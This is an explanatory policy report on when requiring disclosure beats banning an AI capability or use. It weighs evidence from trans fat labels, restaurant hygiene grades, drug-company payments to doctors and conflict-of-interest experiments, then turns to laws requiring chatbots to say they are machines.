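# When requiring disclosure works better than banning an AI capability or use

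## What disclosure rules and bans each try to do

A government that wants to reduce a risk from artificial intelligence (AI) can require disclosure or impose a ban. A disclosure rule legally requires someone to reveal a fact to users, the public or a regulator, while the product or practice stays legal. California's Assembly Bill 2013, for example, requires developers to post summaries of the data they used to train their models. A ban legally prohibits a product, feature, use or capability, either for everyone or for a group such as minors. Illinois, for instance, forbids companies to offer therapy delivered by an AI system in place of a licensed professional. A licensing rule is a ban with an exception for those who first get the government's permission. In the United States, a company usually needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration before it can sell software for finding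 tumors in medical scans.

Laws rarely keep disclosure rules and bans separate. New York City forbids employers to use automated hiring software unless they publish an audit of it, which is worded as a ban but works mostly as a disclosure rule. In September 2026, California's governor signed more than a dozen bills on children's online safety. The package barred social media companies from offering teenagers personalized accounts with addictive features and required AI companies to build in guardrails against suicide and self-harm, Law360's *Calif. Enacts Laws To Curb Addictive Feeds, AI Risks For Kids* reported. Guardrail requirements are a third kind of rule, and they appear alongside bans and disclosure rules in several of the cases below.

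Disclosure is the more popular tool, at least in the United States. The American Prospect reports that the federal government alone adopted 133 disclosure measures from 1996 to 2005, according to a count by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who study such policies at Harvard. *Targeting Transparency*, by the same three researchers, describes compelled disclosure as what governments increasingly use when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. In *Justices' "CVSG" Signals Interest in Drug Companies' Challenge*, Morgan (2026), a lawyer at the Washington Legal Foundation who opposes such laws, calls disclosure "the feckless legislator's favorite tool" because it costs the government little, hides the trade-offs, and lets a politician claim to have acted.

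Some evidence supports the critics. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examined eighteen American and international disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. Often the information was incomplete, people could not understand it, or it had no bearing on their choices.

### Who has to act on the fact

Disclosing a fact reduces harm only if someone acts on it. A user may see a label and decide whether to trust the product. The public may also respond, mostly through journalists, researchers and campaign groups, who read long documents that users never open and publicize what they find. A regulator can receive trade secrets that no company would post on its website, and can investigate or fine companies. Some laws address all three groups. According to Graham's *Disclosure Dilemmas*, the European Union's Digital Services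 Act of 2022 requires large platforms to reveal how they came to recommend a piece of content, undergo independent audits, and give regulators access to their algorithms.

The audiences for disclosure need different things. A user needs one short fact when choosing, and an alternative to choose. A researcher wants detail and doesn't mind waiting for it. A regulator most needs the legal power to order changes, because without it an official can learn of a danger but can't require anyone to fix it.

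Disclosure can reduce harm in two ways. Reader response is what people do differently because of what a disclosure tells them. Producer response is how the disclosing company changes its product or conduct because people will learn the fact. The calorie counts that the U.S. Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires on menus are meant to prompt both. Weil and colleagues note that the law enlists restaurants as well as patrons in the effort to reduce obesity. A diner may order something lighter, and a chain may shrink a dish before it has to print the calorie count.

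Disclosure can lead a company to change its product even if few people read the disclosure. The company may fear a single newspaper story, or it may measure something for the first time and dislike the result. Corporate climate reporting has a small but real effect, though hardly any consumers read the reports. California requires large companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions, and in November 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let that requirement stand for now. The court credited studies that found emission cuts of about 7% to 8% under mandatory reporting, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026).

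Disclosure can also take a long time to work. Graham notes that busy consumers may have no real choice or no interest in switching, and that companies may be unable or unwilling to lower the risk even when consumers do switch. American rules on corporate financial reporting, now the standard example of disclosure that works, began in 1933 and 1934 without standardized reports and didn't cover railroads or banks. They improved over decades, as investors, accountants and rating agencies gained a stake in them and repeated crises pushed Congress to tighten them. AI products change in months, so a disclosure rule that needs twenty years of revision suits them poorly unless lawmakers plan the revisions from the start.

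### Why sellers do not reveal everything on their own

If buyers care about a fact, one might expect good sellers to reveal it without any law. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. It implies that, in theory, almost every seller reveals the fact, including most of the bad ones.

Suppose each seller knows the quality of its product on a scale from 1 to 5, but buyers don't. Sellers may stay silent but may not lie. If all five grades are equally common and nobody reveals anything, buyers assume a 3. Sellers with a 5 gain by revealing their grade, so they do. A silent seller now has a 4 at best, so buyers lower their guess about silent sellers to 2.5, which gives sellers with a 4 a reason to reveal theirs. The guess then falls to 2, and sellers with a 3 reveal theirs, which lowers the guess to 1.5 and leads sellers with a 2 to do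 the same. Only sellers with a 1 stay silent, and buyers can infer their grade from their silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

If markets worked like this, a government would only have to punish false claims and keep claims easy to check. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) explain that this requires that buyers can verify the information, that disclosing it costs little, and that buyers draw the right conclusion when a seller withholds it. Their experiment tested the last condition. A sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or said nothing, and a receiver then guessed the number. Senders earned more when the guess was higher, and receivers earned more when it was more accurate.

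Among the 324 participants in the main sessions, senders with a 4 or a 5 revealed it about 95% of the time. Most senders with a 2 hid it, which worked in their favor because receivers guessed too high when a sender revealed nothing. Over 45 rounds, behavior reached the theoretical result only in the version where participants switched roles and learned the true number after every round. Giving them overall statistics late in the session did not produce the same result. Many participants who strategically hid their own low numbers were too trusting as receivers.

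Jin and colleagues warn that the size of the effect may not carry over from a laboratory to any particular market. The direction probably carries over to AI products, where users get worse feedback than participants did in the experiment. Someone who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out it was bad, let alone that the developer withheld a test result that would have warned them.

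The condition that buyers can check claims fails at least as often. Any developer can write that its model is "safe" or that its hiring software is "fair". When buyers cannot test the claim, good and bad sellers both make it, and the process never starts. Jin and colleagues also cite theoretical work from 1985 on sellers who choose not to collect data on quality so that nobody can later demand it. Similarly, an AI company that skips a safety test has no result to disclose. Some companies may stay quiet simply because they do not know what their audience wants to hear, a situation that CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) examines. For example, a chatbot developer might not know whether customers would see strict content filters as good or bad.

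A legal duty to disclose partly solves this problem. Staying silent becomes an offense, so buyers no longer have to interpret silence, and the law can standardize the wording so that they can compare products. VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand silence, which a rule could do by requiring untested products to be labeled "not tested". But a duty to disclose does little about claims that nobody can check, unless the law also requires the test and specifies who runs it.

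### A sum for comparing the two tools

Whether a disclosure rule works better than a ban depends on a few quantities. The calculation below illustrates how they combine, using numbers invented for this report, and the cases that follow use its terms.

Suppose B users of a product gain b each, and H users lose d each. With no rule, the total is Bb − Hd.

A disclosure rule changes this in two places. It removes a share of the harm, the harm cut r, through reader or producer response. It also destroys a share of the benefit, the lost benefit s, by putting off people whom the product would have helped. The total becomes:

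(1 − s)Bb − (1 − r)Hd

A ban stops a share of the use, the ban reach c. The rest of the use continues by substitution, which means that users or sellers move to a similar product that the ban does not reach. That product may be worse. A teenager who loses access to a mainstream chatbot may find one with no safeguards at all. The substitute harm k measures this as a multiple of the harm of the banned product, so k = 1.2 means 20% more harmful. The total under a ban is:

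(1 − c)(Bb − kHd)

Now take 900 users who gain 1 each and 100 who lose 20 each.

| Rule | Benefit that remains | Harm that remains | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 900 | 2,000 | −1,100 |
| Weak label (r = 0.10, s = 0.05) | 855 | 1,800 | −945 |
| Ban (c = 0.70, k = 1.2) | 270 | 720 | −450 |
| Leaky ban (c = 0.30, k = 1.2) | 630 | 1,680 | −1,050 |

The weak label helps a little. The ban with a reach of 0.70 does much better, even though it takes the product away from most of the people who liked it and pushes the remaining users to something worse. To match the ban, a label that still reduces the benefit by 5% would have to cut the harm by about 35%. That is a lot to expect from a label, since the reduction from the climate reports was 7% to 8%. Some experiments on advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest suggest that r can even fall below zero.

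The leaky ban does worse than the weak label. With these numbers, a ban has to stop about 37% of the use before it does better than the label. If the substitute were 1.25 times as harmful instead of 1.2, the leaky ban would be worse than no rule at all (−1,120). Arguments about banning an AI product are therefore often about c and k, that is, how many people will get around the ban and how harmful their substitute will be.

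The answer also depends on how harmful the product is. If the 100 lose 5 each instead of 20, the product does a net good of 400 with no rule. The weak label raises that to 405, and the ban with a reach of 0.70 cuts it to 90. A more effective ban would cut it further.

The formula uses one figure for the share of people a ban stops, both among those the product helps and among those it harms. That may be wrong, because the people it harms may be the most attached to it. If a ban stopped 70% of the people helped and only 30% of those harmed, the total in the original example would be −1,410, well below the total for doing nothing.

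The sum leaves out rights and who bears the harm. If someone puts a woman's face into a pornographic video, viewers' enjoyment cannot offset the wrong to her, and a label does not undo it. In the sum, a loss of 20 to one child counts the same as a loss of 1 in convenience to each of twenty adults, and a loss to a bystander who never chose the product counts the same as a loss to a user who did. It also works badly for rare disasters. If a model might help someone start an epidemic, H could be zero for years and then enormous, and nobody can estimate r from experience when the first failure is already the disaster.

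### Why American courts accept disclosure more readily

A US legislature that prefers a ban may still pass a disclosure rule because the rule is more likely to survive in court. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, and much of what AI products do is produce words and images. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to that interest.

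The most recent major example is a Colorado law that forbade licensed counselors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. A counselor who only talks with clients sued, and in March 2026 eight of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with her. *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) holds that the law, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on viewpoint, and that calling the therapy "treatment" did not turn it into conduct. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had applied too lenient a test. The ruling concerns a human speaker and does not settle how courts should treat a chatbot's output. NetChoice, a technology industry group with a stake in AI regulation, already reads it as a warning to states whose AI bills prohibit certain outputs or mandate disclosures.

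Courts review requirements to state facts more leniently under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court case in which one advertisement raised questions about both bans and disclosure. An Ohio lawyer advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield. The advertisement included an accurate picture of the device and accurate legal advice, and it promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. It did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court ruled that Ohio could not punish him for the picture or the advice, but could require him to mention the costs. Disclosure requirements, the Court wrote, "trench much more narrowly on an advertiser's interests than do flat prohibitions". The law protects advertising mainly because the information is useful to consumers, so an advertiser has little right to withhold facts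 from them.

Under the Zauderer test, a state may compel a commercial statement that is purely factual and uncontroversial if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) note in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that most disclosure laws survive once a court applies this test. It has become harder to get a court to apply it. Some judges would confine the test to correcting misleading advertisements. Others use intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.

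The word "uncontroversial" causes the most trouble. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. Courts have since struck down cancer warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate and for acrylamide because scientists disagree about the risk. The climate ruling of November 2026 drew a similar line. *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) reported that California may, for now, make companies report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. The state probably may not make them report emissions elsewhere in their supply chains or assess their own climate-related financial risks. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, expects courts to apply heightened and possibly strict scrutiny to what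 it calls "speech about speech" (CDT, 2025).

For AI laws, this means a state can fairly safely require companies to say "you are talking to a machine," but requiring them to say "this product may harm your child" is legally risky. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments. That is sensible legal advice, but the neutral facts that courts accept most easily are probably not the ones that change most people's behavior, so a state can end up with a label that is secure in court but has an r close to zero.

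Bans do not always lose free-speech challenges. A law that regulates conduct rather than speech may need only a rational basis, the most lenient test, although a Congressional Research Service report, *Assessing Commercial Disclosure*, cautions that courts find conduct and speech hard to separate. Forbidding a landlord to use face recognition at the door looks like a rule about conduct, while forbidding a chatbot to discuss suicide looks much more like a rule about speech. The outcome is hard to predict for laws that fall in between. In August 2026 a federal judge declined to block California's restrictions on personalized social media feeds, finding that Google, TikTok and Meta had not shown a violation of their free-speech rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*.

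The rules for disclosure may soon change as well. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view on *PhRMA v. O'Day*, a challenge to an Oregon law that makes drug companies explain their price increases. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026), one question is whether a reporting requirement satisfies intermediate scrutiny merely because it aims to correct "information asymmetries" about a product. The AI company xAI, which is fighting California's training-data law in the Ninth Circuit, filed a brief in the case. If the justices hear the case and side with the drug companies, states will lose part of the legal advantage that now leads them to choose disclosure, including where a ban was never a realistic alternative.

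## Trans fat, restaurant grades and gifts to doctors

Governments regulated food and medicine with disclosure rules and bans long before anyone proposed either for AI, so researchers have had time to measure the results. Trans fat is the most useful case because the United States first required a label and later imposed a ban.

### Trans fat

Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. Most of it in food used to come from partially hydrogenated oil, a vegetable oil that manufacturers treat with hydrogen to make it firmer and longer-lasting. In 2003 Denmark limited industrial trans fat to 2% of the fat in any food. The United States instead required packaged foods to list their trans fat content from 2006, according to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*. New York City and other local governments then restricted trans fat in restaurants, which the label did not cover. In 2015 the Food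 and Drug Administration decided that partially hydrogenated oil no longer counted as safe for use in food, and most food makers had until 2018 to remove it.

Food makers changed their recipes quickly after the label was introduced. In 2007, researchers from Harvard and a consumer group listed 360 brand-name supermarket products with at least half a gram of trans fat per serving. Of the 270 still sold in 2011, 178 (66%) contained less trans fat than before, according to *Trends in Trans Fatty Acids Reformulations of US Supermarket and Brand-Name Foods* (Otite, Jacobson and colleagues, 2013). *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* reports that the average amount per product fell by 49%, and by 30% in the first year alone.

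All of this change came from producers, since the study measured recipes rather than shopping. A company could now print a zero on its label where a competitor printed a three, and shoppers who never read the label still ate less trans fat. This suggests that labeling cut the harm from trans fat in packaged food (r) by about half, a far larger effect than that of climate reporting. The lost benefit (s) was probably close to zero, because the products stayed on sale.

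The label's true effect could be larger than 49%, because the count began a year after the label took effect and missed every product that companies had already reformulated. It could be smaller, because restaurant bans and bad publicity were also pushing companies to remove trans fat.

Restrepo (2020), in *Intake of trans-fats among US youth declined from 1999–2000 to 2009–2010*, compared national samples of Americans aged 6 to 19 and found that trans fat levels in their blood also fell, by 61.9% over the decade. Those years include both the label and the first restaurant bans, so the figure can't separate their effects. The total includes a 60.5% fall in a trans fat that occurs naturally in the meat and milk of cattle and sheep, which neither policy targeted, so something else may have contributed.

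The label left a good deal of trans fat in place, and restaurant food had no label. A product with less than 0.5 grams per serving may be labeled "zero", so someone who eats several "zero" servings a day can still take in a gram or more. Of the 270 products, 92 had not improved at all. Of the 178 that had, 146 fell below 0.5 grams, but half of those still contained partially hydrogenated oil, so only about 73 products (27% of the 270) had dropped the oil.

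The best estimate of what a ban adds comes from a 2017 study of New York State by Brandt and colleagues, which *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* summarizes. They used hospital admissions from 2002 to 2013 to compare 11 urban counties that restricted trans fat in restaurants from 2007 with 25 that didn't. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in counties without restrictions from the change in counties with them, which removes trends common to both. Three or more years after the restrictions began, admissions for heart attacks and strokes combined had fallen by 6.2% more in the counties with restrictions. Admissions for heart attacks alone had fallen by 7.8% more. The difference for strokes was smaller and could have been due to chance.

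People in all 36 counties saw the federal label, so the 6.2% is the ban's effect on top of the label's. Brandt and colleagues counted heart attacks rather than grams of trans fat, so their estimate includes any harm from the oils that restaurants used instead. The main doubt is that New York City ran other health campaigns in the same years, which could account for some of the effect. Nobody has a comparable estimate of the label's effect on heart disease, because the label took effect everywhere at once.

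The label probably also made the national ban easier. By 2015 food makers had spent a decade finding replacement oils for most of their products, so the ban threatened few of them.

### Restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing letter grades to restaurants after hygiene inspections, on cards for display to customers. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5%, that a restaurant's revenue began to depend on its hygiene, and that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%. If those findings were right, the grade cards brought improvements that years of inspections alone had not.

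Nearly 30 jurisdictions, from Seattle to South Korea, have since adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates it examined. Fung, Graham and Weil made the grades their model of good disclosure.

Ho and colleagues also believed the result. While designing a randomized trial of restaurant grades for Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness vary so much by chance that a trial might miss even a 20% effect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they collected 26 years of hospital data, compared with Jin and Leslie's five, and added laboratory-confirmed cases, which are far more numerous.

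Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak in the mid-1990s, mostly from contaminated eggs. Los Angeles County had 25.2 cases per 100,000 people in 1994 and 11.8 in 1999. In neighboring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the rate fell from 24.8 to 11.0. In 1998, the year Los Angeles introduced grades, the rate fell by 19.5% there and by 40.8% in Orange County. Egg producers had responded to the outbreak with salmonella testing and vaccination, which probably explains much of the decline.

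Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. Because the outbreak had largely spared the north of the state, its end in Los Angeles looked like an effect of the grade cards. Ho and colleagues reran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had, and found about the same "effect" there. When they compared Los Angeles with those counties and added a term that the original model had left out, the effect disappeared.

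Jin and Leslie's reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), stands by the decline relative to central and Northern California but concedes that it is insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California. It suggests that the Los Angeles grades may also have improved hygiene in nearby counties. That is possible, but the grades would have had to work at least as well in Orange County, which had no grades, as in Los Angeles, so the outbreak is the simpler explanation.

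Ho and colleagues did not recheck the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and newer work supports the idea that diners respond to scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others. A prominent alert on the worst restaurants cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made those restaurants less likely to get a second alert.

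So diners and restaurants may both have responded without any measurable gain in health. One explanation is that a restaurant can improve its score without making its food much safer. Inspectors can also be generous or inconsistent. The Transparency Policy Project, which still repeats the original illness figures, mentions grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. The way producers respond to disclosure can also do harm. Ho and colleagues cite a 2003 study which found that public report cards on heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected their patients. An AI developer that has to publish a test score will have similar reasons to improve the score in whatever way is easiest.

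### Payments to doctors

Drug companies give American doctors meals, travel, and fees for speaking and consulting. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* (Lexchin, 2026) reports that about 57% of doctors received at least one payment between 2013 and 2022. Even small gifts seem to influence prescribing, since doctors who accepted meals worth $20 or less prescribed more of the promoted drug. Several states required companies to publish such payments, and the federal Sunshine Act extended the duty nationwide in 2013. Some states and many teaching hospitals also banned gifts or restricted visits by sales representatives, so researchers can compare disclosure with bans and restrictions.

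The most encouraging evidence for publishing payments to doctors comes from Massachusetts, which passed its law in 2009. In *Let the Sunshine In* (2020), Guo, Sriram and Manchanda compared insurance claims there with claims in neighboring states. Medical Xpress' *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns from companies that pay* (2020) reported that prescriptions of statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics all fell. Prescriptions of brand-name drugs fell much more than those of generics, as the law intended. But generics fell too, and Manchanda suggested in Medical Xpress' *Doctors write fewer prescriptions after sunshine laws reveal drug company payments* (2017) that doctors who were monitoring themselves might be prescribing too little. If so, some patients went without useful drugs because of disclosure.

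The researchers Chao and Larkin found that some Massachusetts doctors did not change at all. They concluded that "outright bans" may be necessary, as quoted in UCLA Anderson Review.

The Massachusetts law also banned many gifts, so its results don't show the effect of disclosure alone. Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2025), in *From symbolism to substance*, tried to work out which state laws had reduced payments. They reasoned that the federal law should make less difference in states where payments had already fallen because of a state law. They compared meal and travel payments from four large companies before and after 2013, in four states with laws and four similar states without them. They found that the Massachusetts law had cut travel payments by 44% but had hardly changed meal payments. They judged the effects in Maine, Minnesota and West Virginia negligible, and credited Massachusetts's success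 to detailed reports, public data and fines.

Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Each comparison covers just two states over four years, which is very little data. Minnesota's estimated cut in travel payments was about 51%, larger than Massachusetts's, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Minnesota published its data badly but prohibited gifts worth more than $50. It is at least as plausible that the gift limits caused the cuts in both states.

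The federal Sunshine Act is a cleaner test because it requires publication and bans nothing. Congress extended it to nurse practitioners and physician assistants, effective in 2021. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, compared those groups with doctors, whom the law already covered, using data on 1.25 million clinicians. The generic share of the newly covered clinicians' prescriptions rose 0.23 percentage points more than the doctors' share did. The sample is large enough to make that difference statistically significant, but Nadeem and colleagues say it is likely too small to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of these prescriptions, which also left little room for improvement.

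Payments changed more than prescriptions did, mostly among doctors who received little. Lexchin reports that from 2014 to 2018 a falling share of doctors in every specialty took payments, while those who received more than $50,000 a year continued to get as much or more. Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017) found in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* that popular doctors and heavy prescribers kept their high consulting and speaking fees. If publishing payments mainly eliminates small gifts such as meals, it leaves the largest conflicts of interest in place.

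One reason may be that hardly anyone punishes a doctor for taking the money. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Act II of the Sunshine Act*, argued that the law's effect would depend on whether patients or others punished doctors, and that patients could do so only if many conditions were met. A patient would have to look up the payment, judge whether it mattered, and have another doctor to go to. Pham-Kanter also warned that companies would underreport payments and start paying prescribers the law didn't cover. In the data Nadeem and colleagues used, more than half of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants who prescribed had received at least one payment.

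Bans appear to change prescribing more than disclosure does. Psychiatric News (2017) describes a study of academic medical centers that restricted visits by sales representatives. The study compared their doctors' prescriptions before and after the restrictions with prescriptions by doctors elsewhere. The average promoted drug lost 1.67 percentage points of market share within its class, while unpromoted drugs gained 0.84 points. Prescribing changed significantly in six of the eight drug classes.

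The most direct comparison of gift bans and disclosure laws comes from King and Bearman, whose results Lexchin summarizes. They tracked four costly new psychiatric drugs through 189 million prescriptions written between 2005 and 2009. The drugs' market shares were 39% to 83% lower in states with gift bans than in states where companies could market freely. In states with disclosure laws, the reduction was significantly smaller.

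Those figures probably overstate what a gift ban does by itself. The states that banned gifts (Vermont, Massachusetts and Minnesota) also had the most demanding disclosure rules, and doctors in states that pass such laws may already be more skeptical. New drugs also depend more on marketing than established ones do. But the bias would have to be very large to reverse the ranking, and the study of sales visits, which used a different design, also found an effect. Gifts to doctors are also a favorable case for bans, because patients lose nothing when their doctor pays for lunch, and a doctor cannot easily get the same free lunch from someone the law doesn't cover.

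### Advice that gets worse after disclosure

In some experiments, a disclosed conflict of interest did more damage than a hidden one, contrary to the assumption behind publishing payments. In the best known, reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University to value jars of coins.

Students were assigned to be either estimators or advisers. In each of six rounds, the advisers examined a jar closely, knowing that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Each estimator received one adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and wrote a guess. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate. In two other groups, advisers earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value.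 Estimators in only one of these two groups were told this, in a note in large bold type under the suggestion. Advisers also recorded their own private estimates and earned a bonus for accuracy.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| Average | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
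| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Gap between suggestion and guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Estimators became more wary, but they discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more. The estimators' errors increased and their pay fell by about a fifth, while the advisers earned more. The increases in exaggeration and error are statistically clear, but the differences in pay are borderline (p = 0.052 for estimators and 0.07 for advisers).

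Cain and colleagues offer two explanations for the advisers' behavior. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, to make up for how much they expect listeners to discount their advice. They may also feel freer to act in their own interest once they have disclosed it, an effect called moral licensing. An adviser who has given a warning may feel that the listener has accepted the risk and that exaggerating is now fair. The coin-jar experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed.

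Estimators failed to discount enough partly because people find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from a person who wanted their answer to be artificially high or low. Students' answers shifted strongly toward the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

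In the coin-jar experiment, the jars held $18.16 on average, and the estimators who received the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average. People tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice pushed the average guess toward the truth. These estimators still did worse because their guesses were more scattered. Presumably some ignored the advice and others trusted it.

The team therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Participants had much better information, each estimator kept the same adviser for all four rounds, and advisers had to copy out the disclosure by hand. On average, advisers who shared the estimators' interests suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those who disclosed their conflict suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which made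 their guesses more accurate, but Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

Later experiments have mostly supported the result but added conditions. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) found evidence for both strategic exaggeration and moral licensing. It also found that showing people biased and unbiased advice side by side was a partial remedy. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2020) used coin jars again but gave advisers a reputation to protect. It concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

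Other laboratory studies find that disclosure helps. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) acknowledges these findings, and also that feedback, penalties and professional norms may reduce the harm outside the laboratory. But it argues that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor who has had lunch with a sales representative usually believes in the drug, and a patient doesn't know how much to discount the doctor's recommendation.

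The coin-jar experiment's biggest limit is probably that advisers could not refuse the conflict of interest, whereas a doctor can turn down a speaking fee. Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who had that choice tended to avoid the conflict once they knew they would have to disclose it. This may explain why disclosure worsened advice in the laboratory but reduced prescriptions in Massachusetts. Requiring disclosure helps when it leads people to give up the conflict, but it may do harm when they keep it.

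For AI, the result matters most where a product has a conflict of interest, such as a shopping assistant that earns its developer a commission. A notice that a chatbot is a machine reveals no such conflict, so the coin-jar result is weak evidence about those notices. Moral licensing also requires a conscience, which a company doesn't have in the ordinary sense, although the people who design its products do. But a warning also lets a company argue that customers knew the risk and chose to take it. Whether or not a court accepts that argument, it makes the harm look like the customer's responsibility.

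### Whether mandated disclosure fails in general

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should mostly give up on requiring disclosure. Their article *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) called it a "spectacular failure", and they expanded the argument in their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). For a disclosure to work, they argue, lawmakers have to pick the right facts, companies have to state them clearly, and people have to read them, understand them and use them well. At least one of these steps usually fails. Many people would rather get advice than study an unfamiliar decision. Shorter forms help less than reformers hope, because a mortgage or an operation is complicated however briefly a form describes it. Each new disclosure also competes for attention with all the existing ones, so a notice that works in a study may go unread in practice.

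Fung, Graham and Weil think the failures follow a pattern. *Full Disclosure* came out before the critique but still contains the best answer to it. They argue that a rule can work if people get the fact when they are already making the decision, in a form they can use, and if they have both a reason and a real opportunity to choose differently. The company must then notice that customers are choosing differently and be able to respond by reducing the risk.

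The trans fat label met these conditions well. It added one number to a panel that shoppers already knew, shoppers could choose another product from the same shelf, and companies could change the oil. The payment databases fail at the first step because few patients look up their doctor before accepting a prescription. Restaurant grades meet every condition on the list, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated them as a success, but the evidence that the grades prevented illness has not held up. The list therefore needs another condition: the disclosed number must track the harm closely enough that improving the number reduces the harm.

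Ben-Shahar and Schneider are probably closer to the truth about readers, but their critique is weaker when applied to how producers respond. The trans fat label could have failed most of their tests for readers and still halved the trans fat in the average product.

The two sides also disagree about what follows a weak disclosure rule. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that it lets lawmakers feel they have dealt with a problem, so nothing better follows. Fung, Graham and Weil expect some rules to improve over time, as American financial reporting did. The trans fat label did not prevent a ban, although the national one came nine years later. In 2010 Congress required payments to doctors to be published, but it has never banned gifts to them nationally.

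## Sales and service chatbots that must say they are machines

When a customer mistakes a chatbot for a person, the false belief is itself the harm, and disclosure corrects it. Trans fat labels, by contrast, left the fat in the food until companies changed their recipes, and a database of payments to doctors leaves their conflicts of interest in place. A notice such as "I'm an AI assistant" works as soon as the customer reads and believes it, so the share of harm it removes (r) could in principle be close to 1. That applies only to harm from the deception, such as confiding in a sympathetic agent who doesn't exist, and not to other problems, such as a chatbot misstating the refund policy.

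*RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed 503 British adults. Of these, 62.6% had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI system, mostly in customer service.

### Who must say what, and when

California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids people to use a bot online to mislead a Californian about its artificial identity. It applies only if they also intend to deceive the person about the message's content in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. Although the law is worded as a ban, it therefore gives companies a reason to disclose.

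The intent requirement leaves a large gap because a company can legally stay silent about its chatbot if it doesn't mean to deceive anyone about the goods. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) notes that prosecutors may often find the required intent hard to prove. Maine's law does not require intent, and a plaintiff there need not show that the bot misled anyone.

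California has now dropped the intent requirement too, for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The governor signed the change, Assembly Bill 1609, on September 28, 2026. The bill, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), also gives customers a right to reach a human.

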